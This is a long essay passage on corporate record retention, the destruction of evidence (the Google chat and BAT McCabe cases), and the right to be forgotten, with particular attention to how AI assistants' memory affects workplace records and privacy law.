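Courts can still penalize companies for being careless about preserving records. The insurer Prudential sent preservation notices during litigation in the 1990s, but its field managers did not certify that they had complied. According to ACC Docket's *eReadiness*, the court found no deliberate plan to destroy evidence but fined the company $1 million for its haphazard approach. In 2004 a court ordered the tobacco company Philip Morris to pay $2.75 million because 11 employees had not followed an instruction to preserve email.

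In RAND's interviews, company lawyers complained that courts disagreed about how much a company had to preserve, and said they kept too much to be safe. Some thought preservation was now costing them more than producing documents, although most had never tracked the cost. In 2015, the federal courts adopted a new version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs the loss of electronic information. A judge applying it works through roughly these questions:

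1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one? If not, the rule does not apply.
2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it? A company that took reasonable steps and lost a file anyway faces no penalty.
3. Can the other side get the information from another source? If so, again there is no penalty.
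4. Did the loss harm the other side? If it did, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm, and nothing greater.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavorable, or decide the whole case against the party.

When a firm deletes records on a schedule, most of the argument is about when its duty to preserve them began. The heater firm's 180-day setting deleted the engineer's chat in early September. If the firm first heard from the burned customer in October, it had no duty to preserve the chat when it expired and would face no penalty under the rule. If the customer's lawyer had written in August, the firm should have issued a hold at once. Letting the chat expire would then be a failure to preserve it, much like Google's failure to turn off automatic deletion of staff chats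 during litigation.

Courts have disagreed on whether a complaint from a different customer can trigger the duty to preserve records even earlier. In a 2009 Utah case, *Phillip M. Adams & Associates v. Dell*, a judge held that a manufacturer's duty began when similar suits against other companies should have alerted it, years before anyone sued it. In 2016, in *Barnett v. Deere*, a Mississippi judge refused to penalize the lawnmower maker Deere for destroying safety information under its records policy before the plaintiff's accident, even though Deere had long faced lawsuits over mower rollovers. A firm whose products can burn people is always likely to be sued by somebody, so if that general likelihood were enough to trigger the duty, the firm could never destroy a test report.

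### Destroying only the bad news

Some lawyers openly cite another benefit of disposal, which is getting rid of damaging documents. Jones Walker's *Practical Considerations of the Federal Rules Changes*, a law firm's guide for businesses, lists keeping "bad documents" longer than the law requires among the risks of a poor records program. The Supreme Court's remark about keeping information out of other people's hands allows for the same motive, but the motive becomes dangerous when it shapes the schedule itself.

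Sedona gives the example of a manufacturer that routinely destroys test results showing its product is unsafe and keeps those showing it is safe. When someone sues years later, the manufacturer argues that it destroyed the bad results long before it expected any lawsuit. Sedona warns that a court may treat this selective destruction as evidence that the manufacturer did expect one. If the court finds that the manufacturer broke a duty to preserve the results, the same evidence may help prove the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its heaviest penalties.

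Courts also consider why a company started a retention program. Rambus, which designs computer memory technology, introduced one around the time it was preparing to sue other chip makers over its patents. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* reports that the court in Rambus's case against Infineon held that such programs are lawful, but not when a company starts one because it expects to sue soon. The court inferred that Rambus had deliberately destroyed documents while it refined its legal strategy. In 2006, a California court called the same program a "permissible business decision" because it applied regardless of what the documents contained. In a parallel case in 2011, however, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Rambus had wrongly destroyed evidence while trying to become "battle-ready".

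A neutral schedule can also do harm. Suppose the heater firm destroyed all its safety tests after two years, good and bad alike. Sedona's warning about selective destruction would not apply, yet a customer burned in the third year would lose the same evidence. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms*, a 1988 case about a rifle, a federal appeals court dealt with this by asking whether the retention period was reasonable for the kind of record. It suggested that three years might be reasonable for appointment books but unreasonable for customers' complaints about a product's safety.

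Sedona's test for timing doesn't settle the matter, because it weighs information by its value to the organization that holds it. A report that a heater's thermostat overheats loses value to the firm once its engineers have fixed the fault, and keeping it is riskier if a customer might one day use it in court. By that test, the firm should destroy the report as soon as the law allows. The customer would want the firm to keep it for as long as anyone still owns the heater, but under the test the firm has to consider the customer's interest only if a law or a likely lawsuit requires it.

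## The case for keeping the evidence

Archivists, regulators, journalists and people with legal claims care most about a record's value to people outside the organization that holds it. A customer burned by a product usually needs the manufacturer's own files to show what the manufacturer knew, so whoever decides when to destroy those files largely decides what anyone can prove later. Cameron describes the conflict in *The Duty to Preserve Documents Before Litigation Commences*, an article for an Australian archivists' journal. Archivists keep documents as an account of what people did, but once an event leads to a dispute, the same documents become evidence, and the people holding them may want to get rid of them.

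Few people who argue for keeping the evidence want everything kept. They mostly want to take the decision about what to delete away from anyone who would benefit from the deletion. They can cite two well-documented cases, one of which centers on the default setting of a chat application.

### Google's deleted chats

For years, Google deleted one-to-one chats between employees after 24 hours by default. Employees could switch chat history on, but the Justice Department (2023) explained, when it asked a court to penalize Google, that doing so saved only the messages that followed. An employee who realized halfway through a chat that it mattered was too late to keep the beginning.

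Google kept this chat-deletion system running after it had reason to expect lawsuits. It did not turn deletion off for employees under a legal hold, and left them to decide which chats to save. The government said Google should have stopped deleting chats in mid-2019, when it first anticipated the antitrust suit over its search engine. In a later filing, the Justice Department wrote that the deletion had continued for nearly four years and stopped only shortly before the request for sanctions.

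Google was also fighting Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over Google's app store. In court papers collected by Edelman in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that Rule 37(e) "does not call for perfection". It also asked why the chats would contain anything that its contracts, emails and presentations did not. That is a fair question, though it cannot be answered without the deleted chats. It matters because the rule allows a remedy only if the loss harmed the other side, unless a judge finds that the company meant to deprive that side of the information.

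James Donato, the judge in the Epic case, had little doubt that the chats could have contained relevant evidence. He found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve them, and told the jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Donato called this instruction "a reasonable and proportionate remedy". The jury sided with Epic in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much the instruction influenced the verdict.

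The government's two cases had no jury. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but he imposed no penalty for the missing chats because the government had proved its case without them. Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold Is A* (2024) quotes him as "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a written trail for regulators and opponents. He thought this helped explain why the case lacked more blatant evidence. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* quotes him as saying that Google had trained its staff, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence. Google has denied mishandling evidence.

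Judge Leonie Brinkema took much the same position in April 2025, when she ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the advertising technology market. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, she wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on spoliation "may well be sanctionable", but she saw no need for sanctions because the available evidence was enough.

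Deciding a case on the surviving evidence is sensible, but it does little to discourage deletion. If that evidence is strong, the judge has no need to punish the loss, and if it is weak, the other side has to persuade the judge that messages nobody can read were important. Google lost all three cases despite the deletion, but its opponents were the United States government and a large games company, each with a huge stock of other documents to work from. One person suing a company can be in a much worse position. Google's staff might also have written less had they known their chats would be kept.

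### The McCabe case

In October 2001 Rolah McCabe, a 51-year-old Australian who had smoked since she was 12 and was dying of lung cancer, sued the Australian arm of British American Tobacco (BAT). She alleged that it knew its cigarettes were addictive and dangerous and had done nothing reasonable about it. The company replied that it knew nothing about the risk of lung cancer beyond what was already public. The natural place to check that claim was its internal research.

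BAT's lawyers had already reviewed much of that research for an earlier lawsuit, which another smoker, Phyllis Cremona, brought in 1996. According to *Hired Guns and Smoking Guns* (Cameron, 2002), they scanned about 30,000 documents, indexed them, summarized most of them and identified 11,600 as relevant. They also rated each one from one to five by how much it could damage the company, with five meaning a "knockout blow". The work cost about A$2 million.

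BAT kept a hold on its documents while any smoking lawsuit was under way in Australia, and lifted it when the last case ended in March 1998. It then destroyed thousands of documents under its "Document Retention Policy", along with the scans, the index, the summaries and the ratings. McCabe's lawyers had expected something on the scale of the Cremona material. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the lawyers received 844 documents, of which 788 were cigarette advertisements.

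McCabe asked the court to throw out BAT's defense. BAT argued that it had expected no further lawsuits when it destroyed the documents, and that a company could lawfully destroy its own papers even if it expected lawsuits. After a 16-day hearing, Justice Geoffrey Eames rejected both arguments. He noted that several years earlier the company had urged legal aid authorities not to fund tobacco cases, partly because discovery would be so extensive. In his view BAT regarded future claims as virtually certain, and the main purpose of its policy was to destroy damaging documents "under the cover of an apparently innocent house-keeping arrangement". In March 2002 he decided that McCabe could no longer have a fair trial, struck out the defense and gave judgment for her. A jury then awarded her A$687,560.

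McCabe died that October. In December the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the judgment. The judges agreed that BAT had failed to comply with its discovery obligations, but thought an order for further disclosure or explanation might have dealt with that. They also rejected the finding that lawyers had devised a strategy for destroying documents while claiming innocent intentions. Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002) summarizes their test. If a party destroys documents before a lawsuit begins, a court can go beyond drawing unfavorable inferences only if the destruction was an attempt to pervert the course of justice or, possibly, contempt of court. McCabe had alleged neither. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal and did not say whether the test was right.

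Nobody on appeal disputed that BAT could still expect lawsuits like McCabe's when it destroyed the documents, but the two courts disagreed about what followed from that. Eames asked how the destruction had affected the trial, while the Court of Appeal asked whether the company had committed a wrong. *Destruction of Documents Before Proceedings Commence* (Cameron and Liberman, 2003) argues that a civil court should ask whether a fair trial is still possible, because its job is to settle the dispute in front of it. Otherwise, the paper says, the period before a lawsuit becomes "a window of opportunity" for destroying evidence. The argument is persuasive about fairness to the plaintiff, although it would be hard on a firm that had cleared out its files in good faith.

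The appeal judges also saw nothing sinister in BAT's destruction of the database. They thought a company getting rid of its paper would naturally get rid of the computer copy too. A records manager would agree, because a document hasn't been destroyed if a good copy remains. But the database was also the only way to find out what the missing papers had been.

Later evidence supported the trial judge. *Appendix 16.1 McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* (Liberman and Flintoff, 2019) describes the testimony of Frederick Gulson, who was company secretary and lawyer at BAT's Australian predecessor in 1989 and 1990. Gulson said the written policy was to destroy documents at set times, whether they were helpful or harmful. He said the real policy, as senior lawyers explained it to him, was to remove the harmful ones, and that nobody wrote this down because a court might one day read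 it. He repeated this under oath in the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco industry. Judge Gladys Kessler found him credible and concluded that BAT companies had one overriding purpose, "to prevent disclosure of evidence in litigation".

Gulson left years before the 1998 destruction, so he could not say what anyone intended then. But if his account is right, nobody could have distinguished the policy from a genuine retention schedule by reading it.

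In 2006 the state of Victoria passed an act that made it a specific crime to destroy documents reasonably likely to be needed as evidence. A second act that year let judges respond to missing documents by presuming disputed facts, shifting the burden of proof or striking out a defense, without first having to find that a crime had been committed. McCabe's family and BAT settled in 2011 on confidential terms, so no court decided what the company had known.

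The new powers do not settle how far ahead a company must anticipate claims. Cameron argues that a company whose product harms people every time they use it, as cigarettes do, may never be entitled to destroy documents about that harm. She distinguishes such products from those that fail occasionally, such as soda bottles that explode. In her view, a company with a harmless business, no past claims and no warning of a new one can clear out its files, and she accepts that a plaintiff may then have no remedy. A heater maker falls between these cases, and much would depend on how many customers had complained before.

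She also gives an example in which a neutral schedule destroyed the evidence. Wet 'n' Wild, a water park in Nevada, destroyed its first-aid logs at the end of every season. A man named Reingold broke his hip there in July 1989, and when he sued two years later, the park had no record of earlier falls on the slide. The park said it had followed its normal practice. Nevada's highest court ruled that because the park destroyed the logs before the legal deadline for suing had passed, it had to accept the unfavorable inferences from their absence.

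### Who has to make a record, and when

While lawsuits deal with the destruction of records after it happens, governments and some regulators also require people to create records. Under the US Federal Records Act, agencies must "make and preserve" adequate documentation of their decisions and activities, and regulations extend this to important decisions that officials reach orally. The stated aims include allowing scrutiny by Congress and protecting the rights of people whom the government affects. An agency can destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, which has no reason to hide the agency's mistakes.

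The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an undated memorandum to agencies, says that using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. The test is whether the agency relied on the material, circulated it, or saved it in its own systems for official use.

| AI material | Probably a record if | Probably not a record if |
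|---|---|---|
| A prompt | The agency saves it and staff share it or use it for official business | It serves only the user's convenience |
| An answer or draft | The agency saves it and uses it for official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Meeting notes | Staff circulate them or treat them as the official account | One person keeps them as a reminder |
| A log of someone's AI use | The agency captures it for an investigation | It only sits in the AI system |

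Two scenarios in the memorandum show how much a log's status as a record depends on what happens later. In one, an employee asks an AI system some questions for a white paper and keeps the log switched on in case she needs to look back. Her assignment changes, and she never shares or uses the answers. The log is probably not a record. In the other, an agency's security staff suspect an employee of misusing its resources, so they capture the log of that person's AI use and put it in the case file. That log is a record, even if its text is identical to the first log's.

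This is a practical line, because otherwise agencies would have to schedule every idle question. But it leaves the important decision with the agency. If the heater firm's engineer worked for the government, the finished test plan would be a record, while the chat that mentioned the thermostat might well be only personal notes, which the agency could delete at any time. An investigator could turn the chat into a record by capturing it, if it still existed. The memorandum also lets agencies destroy records used only to create a later record once the later one exists, which would probably cover many transcripts behind official minutes. Legal holds still apply, since the memorandum deals only with records law.

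American brokerage firms have less discretion because a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, 17a-4, requires them to keep business communications for at least three years, whether or not anyone relied on them. Staff got around the rule by using WhatsApp and personal texts, which regulators call off-channel messaging. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to two regulators over such messages, and by early 2025 the same two had collected more than $3 billion from over 100 firms. The regulators did not have to show that the missing messages hid any wrongdoing. Two of the commission's members urged it in 2024 to rethink the approach, and new cases slowed sharply after its leadership changed in 2025. It is less clear whether questions typed to an AI assistant count as communications under the rule.

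The European Union's AI Act requires a different kind of record. AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, must automatically log events so that people can trace what went wrong. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The heater firm's engineer was using a general assistant to draft a test plan, which would not normally count as high-risk. Even if it did, a firm that kept its March logs for only the six-month minimum would have lost them before the customer sued in November.

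Journalists have obtained some officials' AI chats under public records laws, which can cover more than the National Archives' test does. In March 2025, after a freedom of information request, *New Scientist* published details of how Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, reporters in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. The logs showed staff using it for tasks such as writing letters to residents and policy documents.

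Some of Kyle's questions look like the white-paper researcher's, since an American agency might have called them personal notes. British law, however, covers recorded information that a public body holds, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Washington logs matter more for accountability because they concern text that residents received or that shaped policy. The log shows which parts of the city's final letter a person asked for, which the letter alone does not show.

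### Too much to search

A serious objection to this view is that a company can hide a damaging document just as well by surrounding it with harmless ones. The Cremona case supports this objection. BAT disclosed 11,600 relevant documents, and Cremona's lawyers requested 200 of them. They could have used the company's own ratings to decide which to request, but those ratings were for BAT's lawyers. For most practical purposes, the evidence was out of reach even before BAT destroyed it.

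Volume matters less than it did, since software can now read 11,600 documents in an afternoon. Under Victoria's law, according to Mondaq's *Document Retention and Destruction*, a company that can't find files it has stored in a warehouse could also face the same civil consequences as one that has destroyed them. The objection still has force for AI chats, because 2,000 people's conversations will include many half-formed worries about products, most of them mistaken, and a search would return those along with the warning about the thermostat.

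Archivists have long practiced appraisal, which means deciding which records have lasting value and discarding the rest. The US National Archives keeps only about 1% to 3% of the records the federal government creates. In *Modern Archives* (1956), T. R. Schellenberg, who worked there, distinguished a record's primary value to the office that made it from its secondary value to other people, as evidence of what the office did or for the information it contains. Sedona's test measures mostly primary value. An appraiser who followed Schellenberg would keep a report on an overheating thermostat after the firm's engineers had finished with it, but would discard the supplier's invoices.

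The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued in 1922 that an archivist who chose what to destroy would lose the impartiality that made archives trustworthy, so the office that created the records should choose. McCabe's case is a good argument against his view, because BAT's lawyers had in effect appraised 30,000 documents with great care, but on the company's behalf.

Independent appraisers can also fail if they don't know about a dispute. In 1990 the government of Queensland destroyed the papers of an inquiry into a youth detention center, after receiving notice that people might need them for a lawsuit. The state archivist had approved the destruction, but critics say the government had not told her about the notice.

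A private firm has no state archivist, so its own records managers write the schedule. They can appraise classes of documents far more easily than stray remarks. They would put safety tests in a class to keep, but the engineer's warning is in a chat about drafting a plan. ChatGPT's background process reads such chats one by one and selects from them, which no human appraiser would have time to do. But it selects what is likely to help the same user next time, and once the engineer has moved to another product, it may no longer select a worry about the old thermostat.

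## The case for letting people's pasts be forgotten

The engineer who worried about the thermostat also has an interest in whether that remark is kept, as does anyone whose rough ideas, bad weeks or old quarrels end up in an assistant's memory. Some scholars and privacy lawyers think institutions should forget much of this. They sympathize with the individuals, but they mainly argue that a society works better when people can move past their mistakes.

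### Institutions that forget on purpose

Blanchette and Johnson made this argument in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002). They observed that debates about privacy dealt with who could collect or see personal information and treated how long it was kept as an afterthought. Paper files took up room and were hard to search, so offices generally got rid of them without ever deciding that forgetting was good policy. Cheap electronic storage made remembering the default, though some electronic records became unreadable. Westchester County, New York, still had its first book of records, from 1684, but could no longer read its first computer tapes, from 1977.

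People who expect everything they do to stay on file will hesitate before doing anything, and a democracy needs citizens who can think and act for themselves. Blanchette and Johnson accept that the opposite extreme is also bad, because people don't learn responsibility if nobody holds them to account. They looked at three areas where American law had already tried to balance these concerns.

Bankruptcy law cancels debts so that people can start again. It also helps creditors, who would otherwise race one another to collect, by gathering all the debtor's assets in a single nationwide process. Governments had their own reason for it, which was to get entrepreneurs back in business after financial crises. Laws on juvenile crime can also give people a fresh start. In the 1990s, Virginia automatically erased the record of a serious juvenile offense when the person turned 29, and could erase lesser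 ones at 19 if the person had stayed out of court for five years. Erasing these records also benefits the public, because a teenager with a permanent record is more likely to remain a criminal.

Credit files were harder to limit, since lenders pay credit bureaus to find past failures. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which took effect in 1971, made the bureaus drop most bad news after seven years, but exempted reports for large loans and for jobs above a certain salary. Equifax, one of the bureaus, also got around the limit by sometimes stating in its reports that the law prevented it from passing on anything older from a former employer. It included that sentence only when it believed there was something bad to pass on, so an employer could learn a good deal from it. A judge at the Federal Trade Commission ruled that this broke the law.

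Blanchette and Johnson concluded that forgetting wins political support when institutions also gain from it. Employers do gain, because staff who fear a permanent record will be slower to admit mistakes or ask basic questions.

None of this excuses companies that destroy evidence. In *Seven types of forgetting* (2008), the British anthropologist Paul Connerton distinguishes repressive erasure, in which the powerful remove a past that embarrasses them, from prescriptive forgetting, in which the parties to a quarrel agree to put it aside. The Athenians did the latter after their civil war in 403 BC, when they swore not to pursue old wrongs. People can announce prescriptive forgetting publicly because everyone involved expects to benefit. Another type, annulment, is a response to having too much information, and an ordinary retention schedule comes close to it. According to its former company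 secretary, British American Tobacco's real policy was one that nobody dared to write down, which makes it repressive erasure.

### Expiry dates

In *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known proposal for restoring forgetting. One of his examples of why it is needed is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist in his sixties. In 2006 an American border guard looked him up online, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and barred him from the United States. Mayer-Schönberger wanted software to ask for an expiry date whenever someone saved a file and to delete the file on that date. Users could choose any date. He mainly wanted to make them think about how long the information would matter, and to make keeping it forever a deliberate choice.

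*Delete* appeared in the same year as Bell and Gemmell's *Total Recall*. Both books expected forgetting to die out soon, as Blanchette pointed out in a review of the two, but only *Total Recall* welcomed the prospect.

In *Delete*, Mayer-Schönberger also tells the story of Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who lost her chance of a teaching degree over a photo she had posted online of herself drinking in a pirate hat. Critics doubted that expiry dates would address the real problem. *When Folly Is Forever*, a review from EPPC, an American conservative think tank, argued that her trouble came from mixing private and public life, and that a little self-censorship might do people good. This is reasonable advice about social media, but it is less useful to employees whose jobs now involve thinking aloud to an AI assistant, or whose managers enter information about them into one.

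A more technical objection, made in slides from TU Dresden, is that nobody can make forgetting reliable across the internet. If one party deletes its copy while another keeps one, the party that kept it has the advantage, so deleting first would be foolish. The objection is weaker inside a company, where one organization chooses the software and can set a rule for everybody, but it still applies between the company and its staff. Employees forget whether or not the firm deletes its records, so a firm that keeps everything has an automatic advantage over them.

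### When only one side forgets

Dorri and Zwick (2025) build a theory around this advantage in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*. Two people who deal with each other for years both forget most of what passed between them, and each relies on the other forgetting. That lets them forgive small offenses and change their minds, and it limits how much either can use the past against the other. An AI system that logs every conversation never loses the details. Dorri and Zwick use the term "memory power asymmetry" for the resulting imbalance, in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history far better than the other.

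This imbalance differs from ordinary secrecy because both sides were there when the information came up. It also differs from a breach of privacy because it exists even if the company running the system never leaks or misuses anything. Users who know that the system keeps everything may watch what they say.

The paper describes four ways in which better memory becomes power. The system can bring up some past episodes and leave out others. It can settle what happened, because a log looks more reliable than someone's recollection. People come to depend on it for their own history and find it hard to leave. Over time, it also accumulates a record of their weak points. In the paper's example, a customer disputes a company's decision, and the company cites archived conversations that the customer has no copy of. An employee contesting a performance review could be in the same position.

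Dorri and Zwick expect moderate AI memory to help people and very long memory across many parts of life to harm them, with the turning point depending on how much people trust the provider. They offer no data, and they write about consumers rather than employees. Some of the theory also assumes better memory than current products have. For example, ChatGPT's memory summary is an unreliable record of past conversations, so a manager who trusts it could make disputes about what happened worse.

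They propose two remedies, deletion and equal access to the records. At work, access may matter more. ChatGPT users can open their own chat logs, which removes much of the imbalance between them and the software. The larger imbalance is between an employee and the colleagues or managers who have described that employee to their own assistants.

### What happened when institutions cleared records

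Nobody seems to have measured what happens to employees when an assistant forgets their mistakes. The closest evidence is about people whose criminal or credit records an institution cleared. Those records cover more serious problems than a missed deadline, and the people reading them are usually strangers.

Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied people in Michigan who persuaded a court to clear their convictions. Within a year, their wages were on average more than 22% above their previous trend, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found steadier jobs. They also committed very few crimes afterward. But only 6.5% of those eligible had their records cleared within five years. People who complete a court application may well be about to look for work anyway, so some of the gain might have come without expungement.

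In 2014, California voters approved Proposition 47, which allowed courts to reduce some past felonies to misdemeanors. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, used tax data to follow people whose convictions were reduced. In one county, some people had asked for the reduction, but officials reduced many more convictions without being asked, in an order close to random. Those who had probably asked were more likely to find work afterwards, while the others saw no gain. The economists then told some of the others about their reductions. This made no difference either, so not knowing about the change probably doesn't explain the result.

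A reduced conviction is still a conviction, so the same economists then studied complete removal. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) links court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and a Texas county to tax data. It uses a rule in the Fair Credit Reporting Act that, for most jobs, bars background-check companies from reporting charges that never led to a conviction once they are seven years old. The companies seem to obey the rule. In one large company's checks, which covered more than 11 million charges, no such charge appeared after seven years.

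Employment did not rise when these charges dropped off people's reports. It also did not rise in Maryland, where convictions drop off too for lower-paid jobs. Pennsylvania began automatically sealing charges in 2019, some only 18 months old. This had no detectable effect on employment either, although the pandemic began partway through and makes the result hard to interpret.

The exception was gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. About three people in a thousand did such work two years before their records were cleared, and the share rose by four in a thousand within a year of clearing. These platforms run a background check and ask for little else, while an ordinary employer also sees gaps and poor jobs on a résumé. Agan and colleagues think this difference explains the general result, because a record leads to a lost job early on and then to worse jobs, and clearing the record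 years later leaves that history in place.

According to *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a Census Bureau working paper, most of the earnings gap between workers with and without a criminal record comes from differences that existed before the record.

Credit files provide a cleaner test because two similar groups lose their bankruptcy marks at different times. Credit bureaus remove a Chapter 13 personal bankruptcy after seven years and a Chapter 7 after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared people whose mark had just disappeared with people who still had three years to wait. Over three years, removing the mark raised average credit card limits by $1,328, or about half, from $2,784. Employment hardly changed. Using tax records for about 3.5 million people, the economists could rule out an increase of more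 than 0.4 percentage points.

One study looked at people whose bankruptcies had recently disappeared from their credit files, so lenders and employers could no longer see them. These people were still more likely than others with similar credit scores to fall behind on new credit cards, so the old information was useful to lenders. It was nearly useless to employers, because these people were about as likely as the others to keep their jobs.

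In Sweden, by contrast, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* that an extra year with a bad mark on a credit file cut employment by three percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that the results differ because late payment is rare in Sweden, so a bad mark gives employers more information. Under 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and about the same share on other loans, while about a fifth of American households were late on some debt.

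These results give limited support to forgetting at work. If the harm comes early, deleting a note about someone's mistake after five years won't restore a promotion they lost because of it in the first year. Deletion should help most where the note alone decides the outcome, as when software removes anyone with a past warning from a shortlist. The Swedish result could support arguments for or against deletion. A surviving note about one person's bad month could do real damage if nobody else in the office has one, but if assistants recorded everyone's bad months, managers might learn to ignore them.

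The bankruptcy findings support limiting who can use old information rather than destroying it. A past error in a safety test may matter when the firm decides who should sign off the next test, but it is irrelevant when the firm chooses a sales office manager.

### Guessing when the record is hidden

Hiding a record can also hurt people who never had one. Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal history on the application form. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect there. They varied whether the applicant had a record and whether his name suggested that he was black or white.

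Employers who asked about criminal records clearly used the answer. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* summarizes the experiment, in which these employers called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received about 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Some employers who could no longer see applicants' records had apparently begun to guess from race who had one.

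Employers guessed badly at who had a criminal record. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a regular high school diploma or had passed an equivalency test, which predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Employers ignored this difference. The researchers concluded that the policy on its own was "counterproductive" as a way of reducing racial gaps in employment.

A manager with no record of who has taken sick leave might likewise assume that young mothers or older staff will take it, and pass over those with perfect attendance. This is a reason to be careful about which facts an assistant forgets. If it drops the good facts about everyone along with the bad, employees with strong records lose their best protection against such guesses. However, the experiment tested strangers reading application forms, and a manager who works with someone every day has less need to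 guess.

### Storage limits and erasure in European law

Forgetting has its firmest legal basis in European law. In *The historical imperative* (2011), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the French data protection specialist Bruno Rasle says that people use "right to be forgotten" to mean either a ban on keeping personal data indefinitely or a person's right to have data deleted when it is inaccurate, outdated or unlawful to collect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, contains a version of each.

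The GDPR's storage limitation rule lets an organization keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, whether or not anyone complains. It sets no fixed periods, so each organization has to choose and defend its own. The GDPR requires a firm to destroy or anonymize personal data it no longer needs, whereas Sedona's principles only permit a firm to destroy what it no longer needs.

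Under the right to erasure, people can ask an organization to delete their data when it no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when it never had a lawful basis for using the data, among other grounds. The organization normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data, if deletion would interfere with freedom of expression, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

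If the engineer worked at a European branch, the heater firm could use the last exception to refuse to erase the engineer's remark. But the exception only permits the firm to keep the remark. If the firm wanted to delete it, the burned customer could not use the GDPR to stop that, because the remark is not the customer's personal data. Any duty to preserve it would have to come from the rules on evidence.

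The law can also limit retrieval without deleting the record. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, under the GDPR's predecessor, that a Spanish man could have Google remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name. The newspaper kept the notices on its site. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be a document that stays in the firm's archive but that the assistant no longer retrieves. In some situations, the GDPR also lets people ask an organization to keep their data but not use it, except for purposes such as legal claims.

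Regulators have penalized companies that kept too much personal data. In 2022 the French authority fined Discord, a chat service, €800,000, partly because it had no retention policy and still held about 2.5 million French accounts unused for over three years. The case closest to workplace memory involved the clothing retailer H&M. For years, team leaders at its service center in Nuremberg met with staff returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded what they learned, including diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs. Staff found out in 2019, when a technical error made the files visible to the whole company for a few hours. The Hamburg regulator fined H&M €35.3 million.

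In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government case over children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. The government alleged that Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely by default and that, when parents asked it to delete them, it kept written transcripts. A transcript is a derived copy, like an AI memory summary. The case rested on the federal children's privacy law. The United States has no general right to erasure, although since 2023 employees of larger businesses in California have been able to ask their employers to delete their personal data.

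### What a manager's assistant might bring up

H&M's team leaders had to write their notes deliberately. A manager using an assistant can create similar ones by accident.

Suppose that in 2026 a manager at the heater firm asks ChatGPT to reword a message arranging cover for a colleague who is off for six weeks with depression. Three years later the manager lists four people, including that colleague, and asks who should lead a new project. An assistant with a long memory might mention the absence, or rank the colleague lower without giving a reason. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to, but that was about the user's own health. The colleague cannot see or correct what ChatGPT remembers for the manager. Under the GDPR, a European employee could ask the firm for a copy of any personal data it holds about them, but someone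 who doesn't know the memory exists would have little reason to ask.

That note had served its purpose once the colleague came back to work, so the firm has little justification under European law for keeping it. Using it to choose a project leader would probably also break laws against disability discrimination.

A trainee who wipes a week of test data may do it again, so the manager has good reason to remember it for a while. In the Texas county that Agan and colleagues examined, people with a recent charge were much more likely than others to face another within five years, but six years after their last charge their risk was no higher than a random person's. If mistakes at work follow a similar pattern, an assistant that keeps them on record for a decade is mostly storing out-of-date information. In the first few months the assistant's record hardly matters, because the manager remembers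 the mistake anyway. Years later the assistant may have the only detailed record, when the details are least likely to be useful.

Grievances are different because the person who complained may need the complaint remembered. An employee who accused a supervisor of bullying in 2026 would not want a new manager's AI assistant to describe them as difficult in 2029. But if a second employee accuses the same supervisor that year, the first complaint could show a pattern, and forgetting it would mostly protect the supervisor. The first employee might well want the complaint kept in a restricted personnel file but out of every manager's AI memory.

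## What people want remembered, and what memory does to the answers

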